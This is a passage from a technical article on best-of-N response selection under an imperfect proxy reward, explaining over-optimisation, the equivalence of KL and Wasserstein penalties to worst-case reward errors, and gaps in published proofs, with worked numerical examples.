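# Robust optimisation against errors in a proxy reward, and why its guarantees do not carry over directly to regularised best-of-N selection

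## Choosing responses with an imperfect reward score

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the system returns the response with the highest rating. Because the rating only approximates what people want, choosing the highest one partly selects for responses that the program overrates. Regularised versions of the method add a penalty for straying from what the model would ordinarily write. Existing theory explains why such a penalty should protect against errors in the score, but it is less clear how much of that theory applies to the selection rules used in practice.

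For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one each time it runs. This model is the reference model, π_ref, and π_ref(y) is the probability it assigns to response y. The notation omits the prompt because it stays fixed. The score is the proxy reward, R(y), which stands in for the true reward, R*(y). The true reward might be whether an answer is correct or how much a user would value it. R is needed because nobody can compute R* for an arbitrary response. In experiments, researchers either choose tasks with checkable answers or treat a stronger "gold" reward model as if it were R*.

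Developers usually build R by having people pick the better of two responses, then training a neural network to give the preferred response the higher number. Errors enter at both stages. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, measured some of the human errors while building a simulator that replaces human raters with language models. A single rater agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. Raters also preferred the longer response in 62% of cases, and the one containing a list in 69%.

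The networks add biases of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard, and found a length bias in all of them, though not in the same direction. An older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, gave lower scores to correct answers that were padded. Hedging a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. If the sign of an error can change from one reward model to the next, subtracting a known bias has limited use, which is part of the appeal of methods that assume only that the errors stay within some limit.

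### Best-of-N and over-optimisation

Best-of-N (BoN) has three steps:

1. Draw N responses independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the proxy reward R of each.
3. Return the response with the highest R.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) lists the practical advantages of best-of-N sampling. The method needs no training of the language model and works on models whose internals are inaccessible. When preferences change, only the reward model needs updating. However, each answer requires N generations.

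With N = 1, best-of-N sampling is just sampling from the reference model. As N grows, the expected proxy reward of the returned response never falls, because adding candidates cannot lower the maximum score. The true reward has no such guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the top-scoring candidate is more likely than most to have a score that is too high. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when this effect is strong enough that, past some value of N, the true reward drops while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

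Why should the true reward rise first and fall later? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple account for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve, with right answers higher on average and wrong answers more spread out. With few candidates, the averages mostly decide which group supplies the winner. With many, the contest is between the single best-scoring right answer and the single best-scoring wrong one, and the wider curve throws up more extreme values. The crossover comes at roughly

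n* ≈ exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, this gives about 23 candidates. Change the 1.4 to 1.2 and it gives about 268,000. The same kind of defect can therefore ruin BoN at two dozen samples or stay invisible at any N that anyone would pay for.

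Ordinary tests of reward models are a poor guide to which of these will happen, because they average over responses that BoN hardly ever returns. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at N = 64, about half of the selections come from the top 1% of scores.

AlpacaFarm gave an early demonstration that random label noise can cause over-optimisation in BoN. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on simulated preferences with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped at random, then used each model for BoN. Flipping 25% was the smallest amount that produced over-optimisation, and without flipped labels the win rate kept rising with more samples. They put the best N at around 16. Jinnai and colleagues interpret the same curves as showing that BoN gets worse beyond N = 16 at 25% label noise, which they describe as about the level of disagreement in real preference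 data. The flips caused over-optimisation even though they favoured no particular kind of response, presumably because a network fitted to noisy labels scores some responses too highly and BoN tends to select them.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show in *From Curiosity to Caution* how large the drop can be. They ran BoN on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with an open reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by N = 512. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. In one example, OASST placed a wrong response in the 99.8th percentile. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The response works through numbered steps but mistakenly gives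 Raymond half of David's amount, so its answer is 50 pounds instead of 100. It also does not follow the required answer format.

BoN does not always behave this way. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K and on a harder maths set, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically supported decline. In a wider collection of tasks and reward models, the failures were rare and all occurred in code generation, but those pools held only 32 responses per prompt, so this result does not cover N = 512. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in a robotics study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, in which they deliberately put errors into the simulator that scored a robot's candidate actions. On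 one task, chosen because it showed the problem, going from N = 5 to N = 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the reward under an accurate simulator fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. Over all 60 tasks, safe completions still rose slightly between N = 1 and N = 75, from 43.8% to 47.0%.

Whether BoN over-optimises depends on the combination of language model, reward model and task. Users often can't tell in advance whether it will, so a guarantee would be useful.

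### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule for choosing a response. A deterministic policy always returns the same response, while a stochastic policy draws one from a distribution. With three possible responses, a policy is three non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such triples is a triangle. For any number of responses, the set of policies is called the probability simplex. Its corners are the deterministic policies, and every other point is a mixture, such as returning the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%.

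BoN can be described as either deterministic or stochastic, which can cause confusion. It is stochastic before the N candidates are drawn, because a new pool may have a different winner. Once they are drawn, the same pool always gives the same answer, so the selection is deterministic except when there are ties.

Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of individual responses, so no mixture of responses can have a higher expected reward than the best single response. Someone who trusts R completely therefore has no reason to randomise. Adding a penalty can change this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that the penalised problem may have no deterministic solution.

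The most common penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference model:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Suppose π_ref produces two responses with equal probability, and another policy returns the first 90% of the time. That policy's divergence from π_ref is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The divergence would be ln 2 = 0.693 if the policy always returned the first response, and 0 if it kept the original probabilities. For BoN, considered as a policy before its N responses are drawn, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* that the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had often treated this formula as exact. The bound is 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.24 at N = 512.

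The regularised objective is the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the penalty weight. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a β close to zero makes the objective nearly the same as maximising R alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the true reward grows as the reward error increases and as β shrinks.

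KL divergence ignores what the responses mean. Jinnai and colleagues give the example of "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it.", which count as two unrelated outcomes. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by measuring the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between every pair of responses. The work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, added up over all the moves. If similar texts are a short distance apart, moving probability between those two sentences adds almost nothing to the total, while moving it to a refusal adds a lot.

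### Worst cases and mixtures

Another way to deal with a score one doesn't fully trust is to specify the set of errors that seem possible and choose the policy whose worst outcome over that set is best. This is the maximin rule, and a policy's worst outcome is its guaranteed value.

Suppose there are two responses, with proxy rewards of 4 for A and 3 for B, and two errors are possible. Either the proxy overrates B by 2, or it overrates A by 4. The true rewards would then be:

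| Policy | If the proxy overrates B | If the proxy overrates A | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always return B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Return A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Picking the highest score means returning A, whose true reward is 0 in the worst case. Always returning B gives a better guarantee, and the mixture gives a better one still, because neither error affects both responses at once. This comparison assumes that the error is fixed before the response is drawn, so it can depend on the policy's probabilities but not on which response is drawn. The mixture's guarantee also applies only to the average true reward. If the proxy overrates A, the user still gets A, with a true reward of 0, one time in three.

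A guarantee here has a premise about the errors and a conclusion about the policy. In the table, the premise is that one of the two listed errors is the real one, and the conclusion is that the mixture earns at least 2 on average.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different premise, a limit on the average squared error of R over responses from the reference model. From this it derives a limit on how far the chosen response falls short of a good comparison policy. With either premise, the conclusion is guaranteed only if the premise holds, and only for the policy that the proof describes.

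Regularised best-of-N (RBoN) has difficulty with the second of those conditions. Jinnai and colleagues introduced RBoN as a practical rule that returns the single candidate with the highest penalised score, and they supported it mainly with experiments. Ichihara and colleagues then looked for a reason why it should work. They write that regularisation "corresponds to robust optimization", meaning that maximising the penalised objective amounts to a maximin choice over a set of possible reward errors. In the same abstract, they say that the theoretical guarantees are "not directly applicable to RBoN". They point out that the theorem lets the policy range over the whole simplex, while RBoN must choose a corner, which puts all the probability on one candidate. In the table above, that restriction lowers the best guaranteed value from 2 to 1.

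## A KL penalty is a worst case over reward errors

The guarantee that Ichihara and colleagues cite comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy usually makes a long sequence of choices and collects a reward for each. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved it in that setting. Answering one prompt is the special case with a single choice, and there the proof takes only a little calculus. For every policy π, the penalised objective

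E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

turns out to equal the policy's guaranteed value over a particular perturbation set. E_π[R] is the expected proxy reward, Σ_y π(y) R(y). The derivation below assumes a finite list of responses, each with positive probability under π_ref. Leaving out responses that the reference model can never produce loses nothing, since using one would incur an infinite penalty.

### Rewriting the penalty

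A perturbation ΔR specifies how much the proxy overrates each response y. If ΔR is the actual error, the true reward is R − ΔR, and the policy's expected true reward is E_π[ΔR] lower than its expected proxy reward. We want to find a set of errors for which the largest such loss equals the penalty β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Take a single response and write p for π(y), q for π_ref(y) and x for ΔR(y). Consider the expression

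p·x − β q exp(x/β).

The first term is this response's share of the loss. The second is a price that rises exponentially as the overrating grows. The expression peaks where its slope, p − q exp(x/β), is zero, which happens at x = β log(p/q). Its value there is β p log(p/q) − β p. Adding up over all responses, and using the fact that the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, gives

β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = max over ΔR of { E_π[ΔR] − β ( Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(ΔR(y)/β) − 1 ) }.

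This is called a convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel, representation. It expresses a convex function as the pointwise maximum of a family of affine functions. Each ΔR contributes one affine function, because E_π[ΔR] is linear in the policy's probabilities.

Subtracting both sides from E_π[R] turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over ΔR of { E_π[R − ΔR] + β ( Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(ΔR(y)/β) − 1 ) }.

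The literature describes the right-hand side as a game. An imaginary adversary sees the policy and chooses the error that lowers the policy's reward the most, but is penalised for large errors.

A limit on the errors is easier to use as a premise than a price, and here the two are interchangeable. Let S_β be the set of perturbations that satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(ΔR(y)/β) ≤ 1.

For any ΔR in S_β the bracketed price is zero or negative, so the representation above implies that E_π[ΔR] is at most β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). The loss reaches that bound at the peak found earlier,

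ΔR_π(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

This perturbation belongs to the set, because π_ref(y) exp(ΔR_π(y)/β) is just π(y), and the π(y) sum to 1. The worst loss over S_β is therefore exactly the penalty, and maximising over policies gives the theorem:

max over π of { E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = max over π of min over ΔR in S_β of E_π[R − ΔR].

If π never returns some response, the formula for ΔR_π gives minus infinity for that response. The adversary can then only approach the worst case, by making the proxy underrate the response more and more, but the guaranteed value is the same.

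Under the worst perturbation, the proxy overrates the responses that the policy returns more often than the reference model does, and underrates those it returns less often. If the policy matches the reference model, the worst perturbation is zero.

The equality of the two objectives holds separately for each policy, before anyone maximises anything. Brekelmans and colleagues state this as a guarantee: if the error R − R* lies in S_β, then

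E_π[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) for every policy π.

A developer who can compute a policy's expected proxy reward and its divergence therefore has a lower bound on the policy's expected true reward. This bound holds however the policy was produced, and optimising the policy maximises it.

### The best policy and indifference

Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

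This policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor in the proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for R in the penalised objective leaves

E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The last term is zero when π = π* and negative for any other policy. So π* is the unique optimum, and its guaranteed value is β log Z. Any other policy's guaranteed value is lower by β times its divergence from π*.

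The same substitution shows what the worst perturbation does to the optimal policy. Since ΔR(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), the perturbed reward is

R(y) − ΔR(y) = β log Z

for every response. All the perturbed rewards are equal, and someone who knew that this was the true reward would have no reason to prefer any response to any other. This is the indifference property. It also explains why no policy can guarantee more than β log Z: the set contains an error that gives every policy exactly that much.

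### A three-response example

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and that β = 1. The reference model prefers A, and the proxy prefers C.

| Response | π_ref | Proxy reward R | π* | Worst ΔR | R − ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.347 | −0.364 | 1.364 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.344 | 0.136 | 1.364 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.309 | 0.436 | 1.364 |

The policy π* weights each response by its reference probability times e raised to its proxy reward. These weights are 1.359, 1.345 and 1.210, which add up to Z = 3.914. Dividing them by Z gives the probabilities in the table, and the guaranteed value is ln 3.914 ≈ 1.364. Subtracting the policy's divergence from the reference model (0.055) from its expected proxy reward (1.419) also gives 1.364.

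The worst perturbation should satisfy the constraint with nothing to spare, and it does:

0.5 e^(−0.364) + 0.3 e^(0.136) + 0.2 e^(0.436) ≈ 0.347 + 0.344 + 0.309 = 1.

Other errors in the set do less harm. Suppose the proxy underrates A by 0.5, is right about B and overrates C by 0.6. The constraint sum is then 0.968, so the guarantee applies. The true rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2, and the average true reward under π* is 1.407.

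The optimal policy's advantage is small in this example. Sampling from the reference model has a guaranteed value of 1.31, which equals its expected proxy reward because its penalty is zero. Picking one of the three responses uniformly at random has a guaranteed value of 1.363, almost as high as that of π*. The worst perturbation for the uniform policy is about (−0.405, 0.105, 0.511), which gives perturbed rewards of 1.405, 1.395 and 1.289. Because these are unequal, the uniform policy is not optimal, and moving probability from C to A would improve its value against that perturbation. All three policies randomise, and the penalty is much larger for a policy that always returns the same response.

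### What kinds of error the set contains

The constraint applies to the average of exp(ΔR/β), weighted by π_ref. An overrated response contributes more than its probability to this average, so some other response must contribute less than its probability. The adversary can therefore lower some rewards only by raising others.

The more common a response is, the more the proxy must underrate the others in order to overrate it by a given amount. In the example, overrating C by 0.5 requires underrating A and B by about 0.18 each, while overrating A by 0.5 requires underrating B and C by about 1.05 each. However much the proxy underrates the others, it can never overrate a response by more than β log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 0.69 for A and 1.61 for C. The guarantee therefore assumes that the proxy is most trustworthy on what the reference model usually writes, and it allows more error on unusual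 responses.

It also follows that the proxy cannot overrate the reference model's responses on average. The exponential function curves upwards, so if the average of exp(ΔR/β) is at most 1, the average of ΔR under π_ref is at most 0. A proxy that gives every response 0.1 too much is outside S_β, even though that error cannot affect anyone's choice. Fortunately, the bound needs only a small correction to cover such cases. For any perturbation, let

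c = β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(ΔR(y)/β).

Subtracting c from every ΔR(y) makes the constraint sum exactly 1. Applying the guarantee to the shifted error gives

E_π[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c.

The correction c is the same for every policy, so π* is also the maximin choice over the larger set of errors whose correction is at most c. With finitely many responses, every error has a finite c, so the guarantee weakens by c for an error outside S_β instead of vanishing. Whether c is small for actual reward models has to be measured.

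Increasing β enlarges the set. The constraint involves only the ratio ΔR/β, so S_β is S_1 with every perturbation multiplied by β. Because S_1 is convex and contains zero, increasing β keeps every perturbation that was already in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions and show how its boundary changes. They write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so a small β in their plots is a large one here. With a strong penalty, the boundary is almost a straight line whose slope is set by the reference probabilities, and the set contains nearly every error whose average under π_ref is zero or less. As the penalty weakens, the boundary approaches a right angle and the set allows hardly any overrating.

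For the three responses, the effect on the best policy is as follows:

| β | π* for A, B, C | Worst ΔR for A, B, C | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001, 0.069, 0.930 | −0.646, −0.146, 0.154 | 1.646 |
| 1 | 0.347, 0.344, 0.309 | −0.364, 0.136, 0.436 | 1.364 |
| 10 | 0.484, 0.306, 0.210 | −0.315, 0.185, 0.485 | 1.315 |

As β rises, the guaranteed value falls from nearly 1.8, the highest proxy reward, to 1.31, the reference model's average, because the guarantee has to hold against more errors. A larger β therefore gives a weaker guarantee that is more likely to apply. The right β depends on how wrong the proxy is, which the theorem does not determine.

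### How the theorem developed

The single-choice version came first, in Ortega and Lee's *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). They modelled decision-makers with limited resources for planning, using the KL term to penalise moving from a default policy to a better one. With the Legendre–Fenchel transform, they showed that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who reduces the payoffs but incurs a penalty exponential in the reductions. They also derived the worst-case reductions, which match ΔR_π up to a constant, and proved the indifference property. They connected this property to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player mixes strategies so as to leave the other indifferent. On this account, randomising protects against the adversary. Ortega and Lee did not give an explicit set of errors.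 Their adversary is subject to a penalty rather than a fixed limit, so their result doesn't provide a bound against which to check a reward model's errors.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to sequences of choices and to any convex penalty. They prove that the policy which maximises the penalised objective is also optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward without the penalty. They call this striking, since it means that a regularised policy always maximises some reward function. It is less impressive for a single prompt with a KL penalty, because the worst-case reward is the same for every response and so every policy is optimal for it. The result derived above, that π* has the highest guaranteed value, is stronger in that case. Like Ortega and Lee, they restrict the adversary with a penalty rather than a hard limit.

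They credit the first attempt at a robustness result for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus to an earlier paper by Eysenbach and Levine, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019). The entropy of a policy, −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), measures how evenly it spreads its probability, and many algorithms add a multiple of it to the reward to encourage varied behaviour. The 2019 paper also proves a converse, that for any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularised policy is a maximin choice over the collection. The proof sets that reward equal to the logarithm of the maximin policy, so using it requires having already solved the robust problem. The same construction works with a KL penalty, since R = β log(π/π_ref) makes any policy π with positive probabilities the optimum. The fact that a method solves some robust problem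 is therefore not evidence in its favour. The KL theorem is interesting because it produces a particular set of reward functions from a reward the developer already has.

### Entropy or divergence

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) introduced an explicit set of rewards and proved that the entropy-regularised objective equals the worst-case reward over that set. When the entropy has weight 1, the worst reward is r − log π. In tests on four simulated control tasks, standard and entropy-regularised training both reached high ordinary reward, but only entropy-regularised training did well on the worst-case reward. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the average of r − log π is the same objective that entropy-regularised training maximises.

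Eysenbach and Levine conclude that entropy-regularised learning is not robust with respect to the reward function used in training, and that a larger entropy weight shrinks the set of rewards against which the policy is robust. They describe the second result as somewhat surprising.

Both conclusions follow from leaving out the reference distribution. For one choice among n responses, the constraint in the entropy version is

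Σ_y exp(ΔR(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Every term must be below 1, so every ΔR(y) must be negative. The set therefore contains only true rewards that are higher than the proxy for every response. It excludes ΔR = 0, where the sum is n, so in this sense the policy is not robust to its own training reward. Raising β brings each term closer to 1, so fewer perturbations stay under the limit and the set shrinks. For the three-response example, the entropy version gives a guaranteed value of ln 13.25 ≈ 2.584, well above the highest proxy reward of 1.8. This value is correct only under the assumption that the proxy underrates every response.

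Brekelmans and colleagues replaced the entropy with the divergence from a uniform reference policy. The two objectives differ only by the constant β log n, so they have the same optimal policy, but the constraint now has a factor of 1/n in front of the sum. The set then always includes zero error, allows some rewards to fall while others rise, and grows as the penalty gets stronger. In the example, the guaranteed value becomes 2.584 − ln 3 ≈ 1.485, which is below 1.8.

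The two calculations reach opposite conclusions about whether more regularisation gives more robustness, but both are correct. The divergence set is the entropy set with β log n added to every ΔR(y), so the two sets have the same shape. The conclusions differ because the size of this shift depends on β. The divergence version is the useful one for protecting against a proxy that overrates some responses. It is also the natural one for language models, where the reference distribution is far from uniform.

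### Starting from the errors

One can also run the argument in the other direction. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start with a set of reward errors and ask which penalty protects against it. In the notation used here, the answer is

Ω(π) = max over ΔR in the set of E_π[ΔR],

the largest loss that the set can inflict on the policy. Suppose, for instance, that all one knows is that the errors, taken together as a vector, have length at most r. The penalty is then r times the length of the policy's own vector of probabilities. For three responses that length is 1 if the policy always returns the same one and 0.577 if it chooses uniformly, so the penalty favours mixing without mentioning a reference model. Someone with real knowledge of how a reward model errs might prefer this route, since it tailors the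 penalty to the errors and doesn't require accepting whatever set comes with KL divergence.

Derman and colleagues also handled uncertainty about how actions change the environment, which adds a second penalty that has no counterpart when the only choice is a single response. Their motive was largely practical, because solving a robust problem directly means searching for the worst case at every step, while a regularised problem takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. The link between robustness and regularisation was well known in statistical learning theory but new to reinforcement learning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the paper, still named only four works on it in that field.

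Different sets can lead to the same penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues report that Derman and colleagues associate KL regularisation with a box, in which each response's reward can take any value from its own floor upward, independently of the others. The floors are the worst-case rewards for the policy π. This box fits inside S_β and touches its boundary at the worst perturbation, so both sets give the same guaranteed value. But the floors depend on π, so the box moves when the policy changes. S_β is a better premise because it depends only on π_ref and β, so a developer can ask whether the proxy's error lies in it before choosing a policy.

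Brekelmans and colleagues corrected the entropy version, derived the KL set, and extended the results to α-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. They also illustrated the trade-off on a small grid where an agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst perturbation lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With the weakest penalty they tried, the agent behaved almost deterministically and the adversary had little power.

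Indifference does not hold for every divergence. Under a KL penalty, π* gives every response some probability, because the exponential factor is never zero. Some α-divergences can drive probabilities to exactly zero. In one example, the optimal policy always takes the same action, and the perturbed rewards are unequal. An action that the policy never takes can have a lower perturbed reward than the others, because the adversary gains nothing by raising its reward to match.

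### The version for text generation

Theorem 3.1 of Ichihara and colleagues restates the KL result of Brekelmans and colleagues for a language model's responses, with β in the same position as here. The theorem applies to their stochastic RBoN with a KL penalty (SRBoN-KL), which draws a response from π*. They present adapting the result to text as their contribution. They did not check whether the errors of actual reward models satisfy the constraint.

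Their discussion after the theorem contains a slip. They correctly rewrite the problem as maximising the minimum of E_π[R′] over the possible true rewards R′ = R − ΔR. In the last equality of their Equation 12, they then replace E_π[R′] with the penalised objective for R′. But the minimum over R′ already accounts for the penalty, so this counts it twice:

min over R′ of { E_π[R′] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = E_π[R] − 2β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

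The policy that maximises the right-hand side is proportional to π_ref exp(R/(2β)). In the three-response example, this gives probabilities of about 0.422, 0.325 and 0.252 instead of 0.347, 0.344 and 0.309. The theorem and the definition of SRBoN-KL remain valid because neither depends on that last step.

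## The same result with a penalty based on similarity of meaning

Because KL divergence ignores similarity of meaning, some selection rules penalise the Wasserstein distance from the reference model instead. In their Theorem 3.2, Ichihara and colleagues extend the robustness result to this penalty. The theorem concerns SRBoN-WD, the stochastic rule that draws a response from the policy maximising

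E_π[R] − β W(π, π_ref),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. As in the KL case, the idea is that the penalty equals the largest loss that some set of reward errors can cause. But for the particular measure of similarity that they use, the proof has a gap and the equality fails. A weaker guarantee survives.

### Moving probability between responses

An embedding model converts each response into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Ichihara and colleagues set the cost of moving probability between responses i and j to

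C(i, j) = 1 − cos θ_ij,

where θ_ij is the angle between the two vectors. This is the cosine distance. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

A transport plan γ specifies how much probability moves from each reference response j to each response i. The amounts that leave j add up to π_ref(j), and the amounts that arrive at i add up to π(i). W(π, π_ref) is the smallest value of Σ γ(i, j) C(i, j) over all such plans.

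Choosing a policy and then the cheapest plan for it comes to the same thing as choosing freely among all plans that start from π_ref. The penalised objective is then

Σ_j Σ_i γ(i, j) [ R(i) − βC(i, j) ],

and the terms for different j don't affect each other. For each j, the best plan sends all the probability to the response with the highest value in the brackets. SRBoN-WD therefore has two steps:

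1. Draw a response j from the reference model.
2. Return the response i that maximises R(i) − βC(i, j).

The draw moves from response j to a response i with a higher proxy reward if one is close enough that the gain in reward exceeds the penalty βC(i, j). Otherwise it stays at j. The maximum of the penalised objective is Σ_j π_ref(j) max_i { R(i) − βC(i, j) }.

Take three responses whose embeddings lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and call them y0, y45 and y90. Moving between neighbours costs 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.293, and moving between y0 and y90 costs 1. Let the reference probabilities be equal, the proxy rewards 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and β = 1. The values of R(i) − βC(i, j) are:

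| Draw | Return y0 | Return y45 | Return y90 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0 | −0.093 | −0.500 | y0 |
| y45 | −0.293 | 0.200 | 0.207 | y90 |
| y90 | −1.000 | −0.093 | 0.500 | y90 |

The optimal policy returns y0 with probability 1/3 and y90 with probability 2/3, and its penalised objective is (0 + 0.207 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.236. A KL penalty with the same β would give y0, y45 and y90 probabilities of 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426, which follow the order of the proxy rewards. The Wasserstein policy never returns y45, even though y45 has a higher proxy reward than y0, because y45, unlike y0, has a better response nearby.

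The policy changes in jumps as β varies. Above about 1.02 it leaves every draw unchanged, which is ordinary sampling from the reference model, and below about 0.42 it always returns y90. Between 0.42 and 0.68, it moves draws of y0 to y45 and draws of y45 to y90. If the penalty were an ordinary distance, draws of y0 would move to y90 as well instead of stopping at y45, because the penalty for moving directly from y0 to y90 could not exceed the sum of the penalties for the two steps.

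### Errors that vary gradually with meaning

On the robust side, suppose that the proxy makes similar errors on similar responses. Let L_β be the set of perturbations that satisfy two conditions:

- |ΔR(i) − ΔR(j)| ≤ βC(i, j) for every pair of responses;
- Σ_j π_ref(j) ΔR(j) = 0, so the errors average zero under the reference model.

A short argument bounds the loss from any such error. Because the average under π_ref is zero, subtracting it changes nothing, and for any transport plan from π_ref to π,

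E_π[ΔR] = Σ γ(i, j) [ ΔR(i) − ΔR(j) ] ≤ β Σ γ(i, j) C(i, j).

For the cheapest plan the right-hand side is βW(π, π_ref). So if the actual error lies in L_β,

E_π[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − β W(π, π_ref) for every policy π.

This bound needs no assumption about C beyond the condition on pairs.

Theorem 3.2 puts the zero average into an extra term. Its robust objective is the minimum of

E_π[R − βΔR] + β Σ_j π_ref(j) ΔR(j)

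over perturbations that satisfy |ΔR(i) − ΔR(j)| ≤ C(i, j), with β outside the perturbation. Adding a constant to every ΔR lowers the expectation and raises the extra term by the same amount. The term therefore has the same effect as subtracting the reference average from every error. Ichihara and colleagues explain it as a way to stop the perturbations from becoming huge, which is right in the sense that a large constant error gains the adversary nothing.

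If a real proxy's errors satisfy the condition on pairs but don't average zero, the guarantee still applies to improvement over the reference model:

E_π[R*] − E_ref[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − E_ref[R] − β W(π, π_ref),

where E_ref is the average under π_ref. In the example this comes to very little. Sampling from the reference model has a guaranteed value of 0.233, against 0.236 for the optimal policy.

One of the worst errors for the optimal policy is ΔR = (−0.236, −0.029, 0.264), which makes the true rewards 0.236, 0.229 and 0.236. No policy can achieve an expected true reward above 0.236 under this error, so in this example the SRBoN-WD policy is the maximin choice over L_β. The two responses that the policy returns have equal true rewards, while y45 is slightly worse, so the indifference property of the KL case holds here only for the returned responses.

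### The gap in the proof

Theorem 3.2 holds in general only if the bound is tight, meaning that for every policy, some error in L_β causes a loss of exactly βW(π, π_ref). Whether such an error exists depends on the cost.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a textbook treatment, gives the duality that works for any cost. It uses two functions:

W(π, π_ref) = max over f and g of { E_π[f] + E_ref[g] }, subject to f(i) + g(j) ≤ C(i, j) for all i and j.

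Replacing g by −f gives the one-function version behind L_β, but the textbook proves that version only for a cost that is a true distance. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third response is never shorter than going direct. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) has the same result and names the triangle inequality at the step that needs it. An optimal f can take the form f(i) = min_k { C(i, k) − g(k) }. Then f(i) and f(j) differ by at most the largest value of |C(i, k) − C(j, k)| over k, which is at most C(i, j) by the triangle inequality.

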